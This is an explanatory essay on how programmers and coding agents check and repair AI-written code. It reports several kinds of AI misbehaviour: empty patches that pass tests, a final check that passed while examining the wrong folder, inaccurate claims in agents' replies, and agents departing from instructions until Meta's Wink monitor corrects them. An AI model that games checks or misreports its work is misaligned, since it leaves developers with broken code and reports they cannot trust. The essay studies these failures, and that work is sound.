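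Language models often miss faults when they write tests from faulty code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests had a fault-detection rate of 14% when models wrote them after writing faulty code, significantly lower than for tests the models generated independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared unit tests that models wrote from buggy code with tests they wrote from the corrected version. Only 2.98% of the tests written from buggy code failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one, as a useful test should. Because this percentage counts individual tests, a large set might still include one that exposes the fault. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, tended to write more useful tests from correct code, but also more tests that passed despite the bug when the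 code was faulty.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives a Java example in which buggy code treated two objects of different types as different, although they held the same text. A test generated from the buggy code expected "false", while a test generated from the correct code expected "true".

A test is less likely to repeat the code's mistakes if it is written from the requirement, without looking at the code. For example, if a function splits a total into shares, a test can check that the shares add up to the total for many totals. This check doesn't depend on how the function works. If the prompt is vague, however, the assistant can still misread it in the same way when writing the code and the test.

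Tests that people wrote before the new code don't copy its mistakes, but they may not cover what it is supposed to do. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) took 212 changes that developers had made to open-source projects, replaced each with a model's attempt at the same change, and ran the projects' own tests. GPT-4o's version passed in 124 cases, more than either of the other two models. The researchers then traced the code by hand and found that some of the versions that passed were wrong. One of their categories of incorrect code is the empty patch, where the model changed nothing. An empty patch can easily pass a project's tests because the unchanged code already passed them.

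### One project in which the agent wrote everything

Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, followed a project in which Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code and tests for a tool that works out the format of messages used by Apple's software. The tool has about 21,000 lines, with tests of similar length, and one user directed the work through 678 instructions. Because Leith kept the session transcripts, he could count errors that the agent made and fixed before any commit, which don't appear in the project's commit history.

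The surviving transcripts cover 105 occasions on which Claude generated code. On 15 of them (14.3%), a test failed because of a real error that the agent then fixed. Only four of the 15 errors were in the program itself. Eight were in newly written tests, and three arose because the agent had changed the program correctly but hadn't updated an older test. Since the fault was more often in the test than in the program, an agent that responds to a failing test by changing the program could break working code.

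The 14.3% includes only errors that the tests caught. If the agent misunderstood the message format in the same way in the program and in its test, the test passed and the error isn't in the count.

The project had some protection against this. At times the agent deliberately broke the program to see whether a test would fail, then restored it. This technique, called mutation testing, exposes tests that would pass whatever the program did, but it doesn't show that a test expects the right answer. To check that, the project compared its results with those of a separate implementation and passed its output to an existing compiler, which rejected files that broke the official rules. Disagreements with the other implementation or the compiler prompted some of the later repairs.

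### Documentation and colleagues

Programmers can also check generated code against documentation, which the assistant didn't write. It can show that a function doesn't exist, takes different options or changed in a recent version. One of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents got a plot that looked slightly different from what they expected, and read the plotting function's documentation to find out what its options did. A programmer could likewise learn from the Python documentation that the double slash discards the remainder, but not who should pay the extra cent when an amount doesn't divide evenly.

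Colleagues who review the code and understand the project can notice that a feature isn't what the customer asked for or that the same function already exists elsewhere. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 15% of the changes prompted by code review corrected how the program worked. The rest improved things like its structure and documentation. In O'Brien and colleagues' accounts, only ten people mentioned a colleague, and most of them described informal help from supervisors and labmates.

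AI assistants also add to the code that colleagues have to review. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, estimate that a skilled typist at full speed could enter 10 to 20 lines of Python a minute, while a language model can produce thousands. People don't read any faster than before. If Khojah and colleagues' results hold outside the laboratory, reviewers also spend more time on each complex passage when they know that an AI wrote it.

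One reason may be that the code no longer has a human author who can explain it. A participant in the Copilot study said that they could ask a human programmer about their ideas but didn't know how Copilot arrived at its code. A game developer in Khojah and colleagues' experiment assumes that a person who writes something strangely complex had a reason, but finds the same complexity suspicious in AI-written code. The reviewer then has to work out whether the complexity is necessary.

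The experiment doesn't measure the burden on a real team. Its files averaged 77 lines, each stood alone, and the timings count only the time spent looking directly at the code. An agent's change can involve many files, and a reviewer has to understand how they fit together. Reviewers under that pressure may also skip reading the code. One participant would only glance at AI-written code for something "absolutely stupid" and otherwise rely on the tests, which is risky if the same assistant wrote the tests.

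### Asking an AI to check

Programmers can also ask an assistant to check the code. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang and colleagues classified 74,998 messages that developers sent to assistants in their code editors. About 4% asked the assistant to evaluate something. Most of these (2.74% of all messages) asked it to review code, for example to say whether the current version was correct. The others (1.26%) asked it to examine test results or a program's output, and nearly half of those also told it to run commands. By comparison, 24% of all messages reported that something was broken.

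The assistants may have done more checking than this suggests, because the researchers classified only what developers wrote, and an agent may run tests without a request. The study also left out command-line agents, where the pattern may be different. Leith applied an extended version of the same categories to his project and found that 18.73% of the instructions were requests for validation and only 1.77% were reports of a failure. He attributes the contrast to the different ways people use editors and command-line agents. That is plausible, but his figures come from one person and one project, and the agent's own tests caught some of the failures before the user could see them.

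A programmer who asks an assistant to check something usually gets a set of claims in return. Leith split Claude's replies into separate statements and had two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge a sample of about 3,900 of them against the code, the project's history and later events. The two models' results were similar. These are the ones from Claude Sonnet 5:

| Type of claim | Example | Accurate |
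|---|---|---|
| A single fact | The number of tests that passed | 94.3% |
| How existing code works | Which condition triggers a step | 91.1% |
| The cause of a problem | Why the user can't open a file | 89.3% |
| A proposed fix | Raise a limit to recover missing values | 79.4% |

The last figure understates the accuracy of proposed fixes because it counts every proposal the user declined as inaccurate, even if it would have worked but wasn't worth the trouble. Without the declined proposals, accuracy rises to 93.4%.

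Small error rates add up over a long reply. If five claims are each 94.3% likely to be accurate, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 25%. Leith found at least one inaccurate claim in 23% of replies, even excluding proposed fixes.

In one case, a user's command failed because it couldn't find a file that Claude had mentioned. Claude explained that the file was in its own workspace, which the user's system couldn't reach. It then ran the same command in that workspace and got the same error, which showed that its explanation was wrong. The file had never existed because every earlier attempt to create it had failed. Programmers can likewise check an agent's claim that all tests pass by rerunning the tests.

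In this study, a person checked 400 of the AI judges' verdicts and agreed with 93.3% to 98.2% of them, depending on the type of claim. But the judges assessed one specific claim at a time, with detailed instructions and access to evidence. A programmer who types "is this correct?" gives the assistant much less instruction and evidence.

A fresh session or a different model is probably better for checking code than the same conversation, where the original misunderstanding is still in the context. A second model may avoid the first one's mistakes, but it can misread the same vague request. Only two of O'Brien and colleagues' 506 accounts mentioned a second AI, far too few to show whether it helped.

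### Tests shown for approval

Researchers have also tried to make the programmer's own checking easier. One way is to ask the programmer to judge a short example before showing them any code. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called TiCoder that does this. It generates several versions of a function and several tests, runs every test on every version, and shows the programmer the test that divides the versions most evenly. It scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger, so an even split scores 1 and a test on which all versions agree scores 0.

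Suppose TiCoder has five versions of the bill function. Three split 1,000 cents into 333, 333 and 333, and two return 334, 333 and 333. A test that expects the first result scores two thirds. The programmer notices the missing cent in the test and rejects it without reading any code, and TiCoder discards all three faulty versions.

In the experiment, 15 programmers each completed three tasks. In each task, they had to pick the correct version of a function from five. GPT-3.5 had written the four faulty versions, and the correct one came from the published set of exercises on which the tasks were based. On one task, participants saw all five versions immediately. On another they first marked two tests as right or wrong, and on the third they filled in the expected results of two tests themselves.

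| Condition | Correct choices | Mental workload (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 45.5 | 328 seconds |
| Mark tests as right or wrong | 84% | 28.0 | 284 seconds |
| Fill in the expected results | 64% | 29.5 | 254 seconds |

For correctness, only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Both kinds of test reduced the workload, but the differences in time could be due to chance. Part of the benefit came from having fewer versions to choose from. A guess has a 20% chance of success among five versions and a 25% to 33% chance among the three or four that remained after correct answers. This difference is too small to explain the whole gain.

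The drawback is that TiCoder discards correct code when the user misjudges a test. One function had to find the smallest number, counting from zero, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3, and TiCoder discarded the only correct version. Approving a correct example is evidently easier than producing one, although Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might also have approved the test if it had said 3.

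Another TiCoder experiment used larger problem sets and a simulated user who always judged tests correctly. Within five questions, the share of problems whose first suggestion was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. Real users make mistakes, so they would probably gain less. The models are old and the functions short, but an agent that writes its own tests today could still show the programmer one revealing example before it continues.

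### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Another aid marks the code most likely to be wrong, much as a spellchecker underlines words. A language model writes code in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each possible next token a probability. The obvious way to find likely errors is to have the editor highlight the tokens that had a low probability.

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting the words to which the model had given a low probability helps programmers correct generated code. Thirty employees of a large technology company had to correct faulty Python code from OpenAI's Codex, and the highlights gave no benefit over plain code. They fell on harmless words like "def" and "return" and missed several obvious errors. A low probability often means only that the model had several good options,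 such as different names for a variable.

The researchers also tried highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. They had earlier asked other programmers to correct the same code, and they highlighted whatever at least four out of six had edited. With these highlights, participants finished in 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 9.6 minutes with the probability highlights and 9.3 with no highlights. Only the difference from the probability highlights was clearly significant. Participants' code passed 50% of the tests with the edit-based highlights and 38% with none, but that difference could be due to chance. The ten-minute limit may have hidden part of the effect, because many participants used nearly all of their time.

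These highlights were unusually good because other people had already solved the same problems, but they could still be misleading. In a task to convert numbers to base 7, the only highlight was on an unwanted zero. Deleting the zero made every test pass, but the function still failed on one special case that the tests didn't cover.

Gros and Devanbu tried to predict which lines of generated code were likely to need editing, without asking programmers first. They collected faulty programs from models such as GPT-4o, had stronger models repair them with as few changes as possible, and used the repairs as examples to learn from. Their best predictions came from a small model's internal activity as it processed the code, even when a much larger model had written it.

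Gros and Devanbu measured the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a line needs editing and what happened (1 if it needed editing, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If 20% of lines need editing, predicting 20% for every line gives a score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Their skill score was about 0.2, meaning that the error was about a fifth lower than with a constant guess like this, or 0.128 in the example. The predictions are informative, but a programmer who read only the highlighted lines would miss many errors.

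The repairs also suggest that highlighting could help most on simpler problems. The stronger models changed an average of 16% of the tokens in GPT-4o's failed programs on a set of short exercises, and 46% on a set of harder competition problems. A highlight is useful when one comparison or number is wrong, but much less so when nearly half the program has to change. It also can't mark missing code, such as the line in the bill function that would hand out the leftover cents.

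## Asking again: rephrasing, adding detail and splitting the task

A programmer who finds an error can re-prompt the assistant, which means sending another request to get the failed answer corrected. Re-prompting takes seconds and requires no understanding of the code, but it can fail many times in a row because the new message may contain no new information.

### What a new message adds

Programmers re-prompt in several ways, which differ in how much new information they give the model. These examples use the bill function that splits 1,000 cents into three shares of 333.

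| Move | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Divide the bill evenly among the people" | Little or nothing |
| Adding context | "Our accounts system rejects a bill if the shares don't add up to the total" | The missing requirement |
| Pointing out the mistake | "With 1,000 cents and three people, the shares add up to 999" | One case that fails, and how |
| Pasting an error message | A failed test that expected 1,000 and got 999 | The same case, and the test that exposed it |
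| Splitting the task | "First work out how many cents are left over" | A smaller goal with a result to check |
| Starting a fresh session | The original request, sent again | Nothing new, but the faulty code is no longer in the context |

Rewording helps if the assistant misread a word. In this case it hadn't misread one, and "evenly" is no more precise than "equal". A reworded request may still succeed, because a language model can give different answers even to identical prompts. The programmer may then credit the new wording for a success that was due to chance.

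An error message often identifies the line that failed, but the bill function crashes only if the number of people is zero, so an ordinary bill produces no message. To get one about the lost cent, the programmer first has to write a test that adds up the shares, which requires already knowing that they must equal the bill.

Splitting the task makes each answer easier to check. When dividing 1,000 cents among seven people, the programmer can confirm that six cents are left over before asking how to hand them out. But the pieces then have to fit together, and the assistant may write the second step without taking the first into account.

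A fresh session removes the faulty code and any failed repairs from the assistant's context, but it also removes everything useful the programmer has explained, such as the requirement that all amounts be in whole cents.

Coding agents can find some of this information by reading files and running tests, but not a rule nobody wrote down, such as who should pay the extra cent.

When developers report a problem to an AI assistant, they mostly describe symptoms. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang and colleagues found that 14.77% of messages described a malfunction in words, such as a table that updated only after a refresh. Another 8.84% contained a pasted error log, and 3.76% reported that an earlier repair had failed, sometimes as briefly as "still stuck". Some messages may belong to more than one of these groups. Developers rarely named a cause in the code.

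Tang and colleagues interpret the very short messages as low-effort tests of whether the assistant can find the problem by itself. If it can, the developer doesn't have to diagnose the problem, and if it can't, the developer can add detail later. This is a sensible first attempt when the assistant can read the project. It makes less sense after two or three failures, when the only new information in "still stuck" is that the last guess was wrong.

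### What participants tried with ChatGPT

Tie and colleagues sorted what participants did after a failed answer into seven strategies. Splitting the task, rewording the prompt, adding context and pointing out mistakes are forms of re-prompting. Together they account for 94 of 138 recorded strategy uses with GPT-4 and GPT-4o (68%) and 39 of 66 with GPT-5.1 (59%).

| Strategy | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Failures it helped with (older models) |
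|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task | 32 | 12 | Incomplete answers, missing set-up steps, overwhelming answers |
| Reword the prompt | 25 | 9 | Sometimes mistakes and lost context |
| Debug the code by hand | 21 | 14 | Incomplete answers, missing set-up steps, mistakes |
| Point out the mistake | 21 | 5 | No separate finding |
| Move to another part of the task | 17 | 9 | None, since the failure remains |
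| Add context | 16 | 13 | Some cases, unpredictably |
| Consult outside sources | 6 | 4 | Vague or exploratory questions |

The counts measure how popular each strategy was, not how well it worked. The last column comes from the researchers' observations of the sessions, which don't include success rates. Participants also chose their own strategies, so those who debugged by hand may have been better programmers or faced easier errors.

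Splitting the task helped when ChatGPT had tried to do too much at once. It failed when ChatGPT lost track of how the parts depended on each other, and participants then had to join the pieces themselves. Rewording sometimes led to a better answer, but it could also produce a different wrong answer, stated just as confidently. Even experienced participants found it hard to predict how adding code or constraints to the prompt would affect the answer.

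One professional changed the prompts, saw no change in the output and said, "I don't know if it's a problem with my prompts or with ChatGPT." Better wording can fix an ambiguous request, but it is unlikely to help if ChatGPT fails to follow a clear one.

The six people who used GPT-5.1 applied these strategies about 11 times each, compared with about five in the original group. These experienced professionals may have persisted longer, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.1 needed more correction. They added context more often and pointed out mistakes less often, but the group is too small to establish a trend.

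GPT-5.1 also ended many answers with suggestions for what to do next. Participants used them to split the task or move on, but the suggestions could lead participants away from the goal. One participant spent more than 20 minutes trying to add animations that the web page didn't need.

### Debugging and gradual specification in real projects

Many follow-up requests in real sessions have nothing to do with errors. In *Programming by Chat*, 5.86% of messages asked for something new, while 24.84% asked for changes to existing code. Another 7.21% redirected the assistant when its code ran but didn't do what the developer wanted. Tang and colleagues call this progressive specification, in which developers work out and state their requirements as they see results.

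A programmer might see correct shares of 334, 333 and 333 cents and only then decide that the person who ordered most should pay the extra cent. The first answer wasn't wrong, because the requirement didn't exist yet. Counting every follow-up message as a failure would therefore overstate how often assistants fail. But a programmer who had that rule in mind from the start might send the same message, and a researcher with only the log can't always tell which case it was.

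To find larger patterns, the researchers represented each session as a sequence of message types and grouped similar sequences. They used the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages and found six patterns:

- **Focused refinement** (23.8% of sessions) consists mainly of requests to write or adjust code. Only 17% of its messages report a failure.
- **Failure-driven debugging** (19.9%) consists mainly of failure reports.
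- **Extended co-development** (18.4%) mixes building, debugging and checking. Its median length is 27 messages, compared with six to eight for the other patterns.
- **Planning and comprehension** (15.8%) consists mainly of questions.
- **Toolchain operations** (12.6%) involve jobs such as starting servers, installing packages and writing documentation.
- **Continuation-driven delegation** (9.5%) starts with a substantial instruction, followed by a series of messages such as "continue".

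These shares are rough. The grouping scored only 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means clearly separate groups. Many sessions could almost as easily belong to another group, and Tang and colleagues treat the patterns as typical examples rather than distinct kinds of session.

Failure-driven debugging typically begins when a developer asks for a change and something breaks. As these sessions go on, the share of messages that report failures rises from 43.77% to 59.86%, while the share that request new or changed code falls from 32.31% to 20.03%. Developers often stop writing once the code works, so the last message can be a complaint even if the answer to it solved the problem. The rise in failure reports therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the debugging usually fails.

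The sessions do contain recognisable loops. Across all sessions, reports of a failed repair were 2.87 times as common after a description of a symptom as overall, and new descriptions of a symptom were 1.70 times as common after a report of a failed repair. Developers also sent up to 13 messages in a row with pasted error logs.

Some developers apparently start a new session to escape such a loop. A session's first message tended to be the same type as the last message of the previous session in that repository, which suggests that developers were continuing the same work. But reports that a repair had failed rarely carried over to the next session. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers start new sessions to clear the context rather than to change tasks.

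That is plausible, although we can't tell developers' reasons from message types. A developer may have stopped work for the day, and "still broken" makes little sense as an opening message. Opening messages were about twice as long as later ones (1,003 characters against 499) and more often supplied background facts, so a new session may help partly because the developer has to explain the problem properly.

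Starting a new conversation doesn't always prevent further errors. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang and colleagues found that 51.9% of sessions had a breakdown when the previous session had one, compared with 33.6% when it didn't. Faulty code and badly formed commands were especially likely to recur. The cause may lie in the project or the task, which a new conversation doesn't change. Because difficult projects may produce more breakdowns in every session, the comparison doesn't show that restarting is useless.

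### Why most breakdowns have no visible ending

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* also records how breakdowns ended, but only 1,504 of the 16,118 (9.33%) had a resolution visible in the same conversation. The agent fixed 91.49% of these after the developer pushed back, and 2.99% without being asked. In the remaining 5.52%, the developer reported taking over the work.

The 9.33% counts only breakdowns whose resolution is evident in the conversation, and developers have little reason to report success. Somebody whose bill function finally works will probably commit the code or ask for the next feature. In *Programming by Chat*, only 2.65% of messages confirmed that something had worked, while 24% reported a failure. Developers may also finish a repair in the editor or in another session. The true success rate could therefore be far higher than 9.33%, but it can't be determined from these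 logs.

The 91.49% figure doesn't show that agents seldom correct themselves, because the data include only breakdowns that developers objected to. If an agent noticed the lost cent and repaired the error before anyone complained, the data would not include that case. The figure also doesn't show how many messages each correction took.

Agents corrected themselves more often when they received an immediate signal. They fixed about 20% of visibly resolved breakdowns involving a badly formed command without being prompted, probably because the command line returned an error straight away. A misread requirement produces no such signal, so somebody has to point it out.

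### Clarifying the request or repairing the code

Before re-prompting, a programmer has to decide whether the request or the code needs to change. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues studied this choice among 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. The students wrote prompts to solve up to five short exercises, such as counting the negative numbers in a list. GPT-4o-mini wrote the code, and the platform ran it against tests that the students couldn't see in advance.

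If the code failed, the student received it unchanged, along with the failed test. If it passed, the platform had the same model plant a small bug and checked that the altered code ran but failed a test. A planted bug might make the code count each negative number twice or start a loop one position too late. The students knew that the code was likely to contain mistakes, but not that some were deliberate.

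The data cover 2,636 sessions and 6,071 occasions when a student had to respond to faulty code. The table shows how students responded when the first answer in a session was faulty, and how often each response succeeded.

| | Natural failure | Planted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a new prompt | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Edited the code | 45.4% | 67.6% |
| Success after a new prompt | 43.3% | 87.7% |
| Success after editing | 63.3% | 92.2% |

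After a natural failure, students tended to clarify what they wanted. The researchers classified a sample of 204 follow-up prompts. Of those written after a natural failure in the first answer, 30.6% corrected the function's name or inputs and 27.8% extended the task description. One student had asked for part of a list in reverse order when the exercise called for sorting it, so correcting the request was simpler than repairing the code.

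Students more often inspected the code and changed a few characters after a planted bug than after a natural failure. The median edit to a first answer was four characters after a planted bug and 24 after a natural failure. When students re-prompted after planted bugs, they most often gave the model guidance on how to fix the code (33.0% of such prompts across all turns).

Pădurean and colleagues warn against concluding that the type of bug caused these differences. Students saw a planted bug only after writing a prompt good enough to produce correct code, so the planted bugs were always close to a solution. The share of first answers that were natural failures also varied by exercise, at 93% in the hardest and a third in one of the easiest. Within individual exercises, the difference in students' choices was clear in two and not statistically significant in two others. The fifth had too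 few planted bugs to test.

The 87.7% success rate for new prompts after a planted bug is also misleading on its own. A prompt counted as successful if the model's next answer was correct *before* the platform planted another bug in it. The student still saw faulty code and could finish only by editing it, except in the roughly 7% of turns in which the platform failed to plant a bug.

The study still suggests how to choose between changing the request and editing the code. If the code solves the wrong problem, the request probably needs to change. If only one line is wrong, editing it may be quicker than describing the edit. The bill function is a mixed case because the repair takes only a line or two, but the original request left out a rule. A programmer who edits the function without recording the rule may get the same error the next time the assistant rewrites it.

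### Repairing the wrong cause

Repeated requests can fail because the assistant has misdiagnosed the problem and keeps fixing the wrong thing. The best evidence comes from agents working without a programmer. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 attempts at 89 command-line tasks, made with seven models and three agent programs. Two people reviewed each of the 1,184 failed attempts and marked three things: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

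The failed attempts had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and its first visible sign appeared at about step 16. By then the agent had often built a good deal of work on the error.

The most common cause, in 30.7% of failed attempts, was a false assumption about the task or its environment. One agent had to create a shared folder and tried a command that began with "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights. The command failed with an error that sudo could not be found. The program wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Every later step was reasonable given that assumption. The agent created the folder in a different place, set the right access rules there and ran a final check, which passed but examined the wrong folder.

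After the point of no recovery, agents in 24% of the failed attempts spent most of their effort repairing the wrong problem. They had noticed that something was wrong but mistaken the cause. These agents continued for a median of 21 more steps and accounted for 39% of all the steps agents wasted after that point. In another 15% of attempts, the agent kept repeating essentially the same approach.

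Successful and failed attempts differed in how the agents responded to errors. Even among the successful attempts, 71% contained at least one error. Visible warning signs appeared about equally often in both groups, but the agents acted on at least one in 92% of the successful attempts and in only 37% of the failed ones. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed ones took 12.

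Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting how long an agent may spend on a repair. Their numbers give reason to be suspicious of a long repair, but they don't justify a strict limit. Easy errors take fewer steps to fix, so some recoveries may have been short because the errors were easy. "No recovery" is also judged in hindsight, and nobody knows whether a different instruction at that moment would have saved the attempt. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

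A programmer could have supplied that instruction. Its content would matter because a model or a colleague can't spot some errors without knowing the rule that was broken. In a related test, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the beginning of an attempt and judge whether it was already beyond recovery. It detected 18.2% of the unrecoverable attempts when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. Detection rose most, from 3% to 22%, when the agent had ignored a requirement.

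### Another attempt or a better plan

If an agent has the wrong diagnosis, letting it continue should achieve little. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recorded failures, again without a programmer present. An agent running on the model Qwen3-coder had failed to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems in Python projects. The researchers restored 223 of these attempts to the agent's last recorded reasoning before it first tried to edit the project's code. The agent kept everything it had learned about the project by then and continued with the rest of its original budget.

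In some runs the agent continued with no new message. In others it received either a prompt to reconsider its reasoning or a repair plan. A model wrote the plan after reading the task and the record of the agent's investigation. The plan described the likely cause, the code to change and the repair. The model didn't have the correct solution or the tests that would decide the result.

| What the agent received | Attempts rescued, out of 223 |
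|---|---|
| Nothing new | 9 (4.0%) |
| A prompt to reconsider | 13 (5.8%) |
| A plan from its own model | 12 (5.4%) |
| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 (9.9%) |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 (13.9%) |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 (35.4%) |
| The GPT-5.6 Sol plan and a fresh start | 81 (36.3%) |

Telling the agent to think again made little difference. The prompt identified a step that might be wrong, but the agent still had to come up with a better idea, and its own model was no better at this when used as a separate planner. Progress depended on a plan from a stronger model. A second agent, based on Devstral-small, showed broadly the same pattern. It recovered from 14 of 174 failures when it continued unaided and from 53 when given a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol.

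With that plan, starting again rescued only two more attempts than continuing, even though the fresh runs had the full budget and used twice as many model calls. The old context was evidently not the main obstacle. However, this isn't a fair test of starting a new chat after a string of failed repairs, because the researchers had restored each attempt to a point before the agent changed any of the project's code, so the context contained no wrong repair to build on. Both groups also had the plan, so the comparison doesn't show what a fresh start achieves by itself.

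A bad plan can do harm. Patel and colleagues also restored 178 attempts that had originally succeeded. Ten failed when the agent continued without a plan, ten failed with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 failed with a plan from a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking. A programmer who confidently names the wrong cause might have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't test human advice.

For the bill function, a good plan would be "the division discards the remainder, so hand out the leftover cents one at a time". Somebody who can write that has already found the cause of the bug and a way to fix it. Programmers often turn to an assistant because they don't know the cause, so the result is less useful to them. It is more encouraging for a programmer who can pass the record of a failed attempt to a stronger model.

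### Automatic corrections at Meta

*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta built to re-prompt its developers' coding agents automatically. At regular intervals, a separate model reads the record of the agent's work and checks whether the agent has departed from its instructions, got stuck in a loop or repeatedly misused its tools. If the model finds one of these problems, it inserts guidance into the agent's conversation. The programmers set the task and are present while the agent works, but they neither write nor see this guidance.

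Specific guidance gives the agent something to act on. In one case, a developer asked for a thorough review with a particular review tool, but the agent began reading the code itself. The correction named the requested tool and setting, and the agent then used them. When an agent keeps reopening an unchanged file, the guidance is to use the copy already in its history.

The researchers evaluated 10,554 records in which Wink had intervened. In those with a single intervention, a model classified 90.93% of the agents as having recovered. The rate was 94.29% for reasoning problems such as loops, 91.63% for misused tools and 87.83% for departures from instructions. Departures from instructions may be harder to correct because the agent has to work out what the developer wanted, whereas it can leave a loop by doing almost anything different. In sessions that needed several interventions, the overall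 recovery rate fell to about 80%.

These rates are much higher than those in PAUSE mainly because "recovered" means something different. In Wink, an agent recovered if the specific misbehaviour stopped and the agent made clear progress during the next 15 steps, even if it didn't complete the task. An agent that stops rereading a file and then writes a bill function that loses a cent would count. In PAUSE, the final code had to pass the tests.

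In a manual check of dozens of cases, about 86% of the recoveries reported by the judging model were genuine. If that share held across all cases, the recovery rate would be about 78%, plus any recoveries the model missed. The agents received a correction in all these sessions, so the rate doesn't show how many would have recovered without one.

A 15-day comparison in live use is more convincing. Nanda and colleagues turned Wink on for half of the traffic. With Wink on, agents had fewer failed tool calls and used fewer tokens per session, and engineers intervened less often. All three differences were statistically significant. The engineers couldn't see the automatic corrections, so they probably didn't intervene less just because they knew the system was helping. They could still have overlooked more errors, but the simplest explanation is that agents needed less steering.

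## Turning to the web, documentation and other people

A stronger model can write a better plan, but it still works only from its training and the conversation. A programmer who reads the documentation, searches the web or asks a colleague may find something that neither the assistant nor the programmer knew.

Documentation can be more up to date than the assistant's training. For the bill function, a published function for splitting money provides an example to compare. If it turns 1,000 cents into 334, 333 and 333 and the assistant's function returns 333 three times, the programmer has a reason to look closer. A page about the same problem may call the missing cents a "remainder", which is a better search term than "my bill is wrong". The people who wrote these pages also never saw the assistant's answer, so they are less likely to have copied its mistake. (They can still share it, because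 language models learn from web pages, including wrong ones.)

Programmers may search for information to check an assistant's answer or to replace it. When checking, they have a specific claim to look up and may well keep the assistant's code afterwards. If they have given up on the answer, they look for a solution elsewhere, which also needs checking because a tutorial may be out of date or solve a slightly different problem.

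### Who left ChatGPT to search

Few participants in the web page study by Tie and colleagues turned to outside sources after a failed answer, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. Its table of strategies counts three people in the original group, whom the text identifies as two students and one professional. A later passage puts the total at five, with two students and three of the five professionals. The count of three leaves out at least one professional who found a tutorial online.

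Professionals were more likely than students to use outside sources on either count. Four of the six participants using GPT-5.1 did so, and all six were professionals. Across both groups, five to seven of 11 professionals used outside sources, compared with two of 21 students. The numbers are small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that experience mattered more than the model.

Some participants compared what they found with ChatGPT's answer, and others stopped using the answer. One student used Google Images for help with styling because pictures were more useful than ChatGPT's written steps. Professionals found that Reddit and Stack Overflow had details aimed at programmers, while ChatGPT's answers were more general. One participant using GPT-5.1 preferred following a tutorial because "It feels like I'm actually coding."

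Another GPT-5.1 participant worked out what to ask by using the search engine's autocomplete, which suggested technical terms that also helped the participant remember relevant code. This is a simple remedy for not knowing the words for what one wants, a problem that several people in the original group had. Recognising the right term in a list is often easier than thinking of it, and the programmer can then use it in a search or in the next prompt.

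Programmers turn to other sources only if they suspect that the assistant is the problem. One professional gave up on ChatGPT after four failed attempts and found a useful tutorial. A student made ten failed attempts, blamed themselves and never looked for an alternative. In interviews after the task, seven participants said they would prefer online resources or documentation for similar tasks in future. Fewer than seven had used them during this task.

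### Readers who could search and still missed errors

People with access to outside sources can still miss a wrong answer. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared each answer, sentence by sentence, with the human answer the questioner had accepted, also consulted documentation and tutorials, and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

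The researchers marked an answer incorrect if it contained even one false statement, so some of these answers may still have contained useful code. They also used the accepted human answers as part of their standard, so the study doesn't show how often those were wrong. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the 52% figure is weak evidence about current assistants.

The pattern of errors may be more durable. ChatGPT was wrong on 58% of the least-viewed questions and 45% of the most-viewed ones. It was also wrong on 58% of questions posted after its release, compared with 47% of older ones. Kabir and colleagues attribute these differences to how much the training data contained about each topic. If they are right, programmers have most reason to consult documentation when a tool is new or obscure, although such tools will also have fewer tutorials and forum answers.

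The researchers then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to judge answers to some of these questions. For each question, participants saw one answer from ChatGPT and one from a person, without being told which was which. They could search Google, read documentation and run the code, but they still failed to recognise incorrect ChatGPT answers 39% of the time. Seven of the 12 said that clear, thorough explanations had made wrong answers convincing. Participants missed errors especially often when checking meant running code or reading long documentation.

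Participants had only 20 minutes to judge about five questions with two answers each, or roughly two minutes per answer. They also weren't allowed to use Stack Overflow, because they might have found the human answer there. A programmer with more time and no such restriction would probably do better. But participants always had a second answer to compare and knew that their job was to find mistakes, and neither is usual at work.

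### Package names that do not exist

An outside source is most useful when it can settle a narrow question, such as whether a package exists. A package is a bundle of code that programmers download by name from a registry like PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Assistants sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published.

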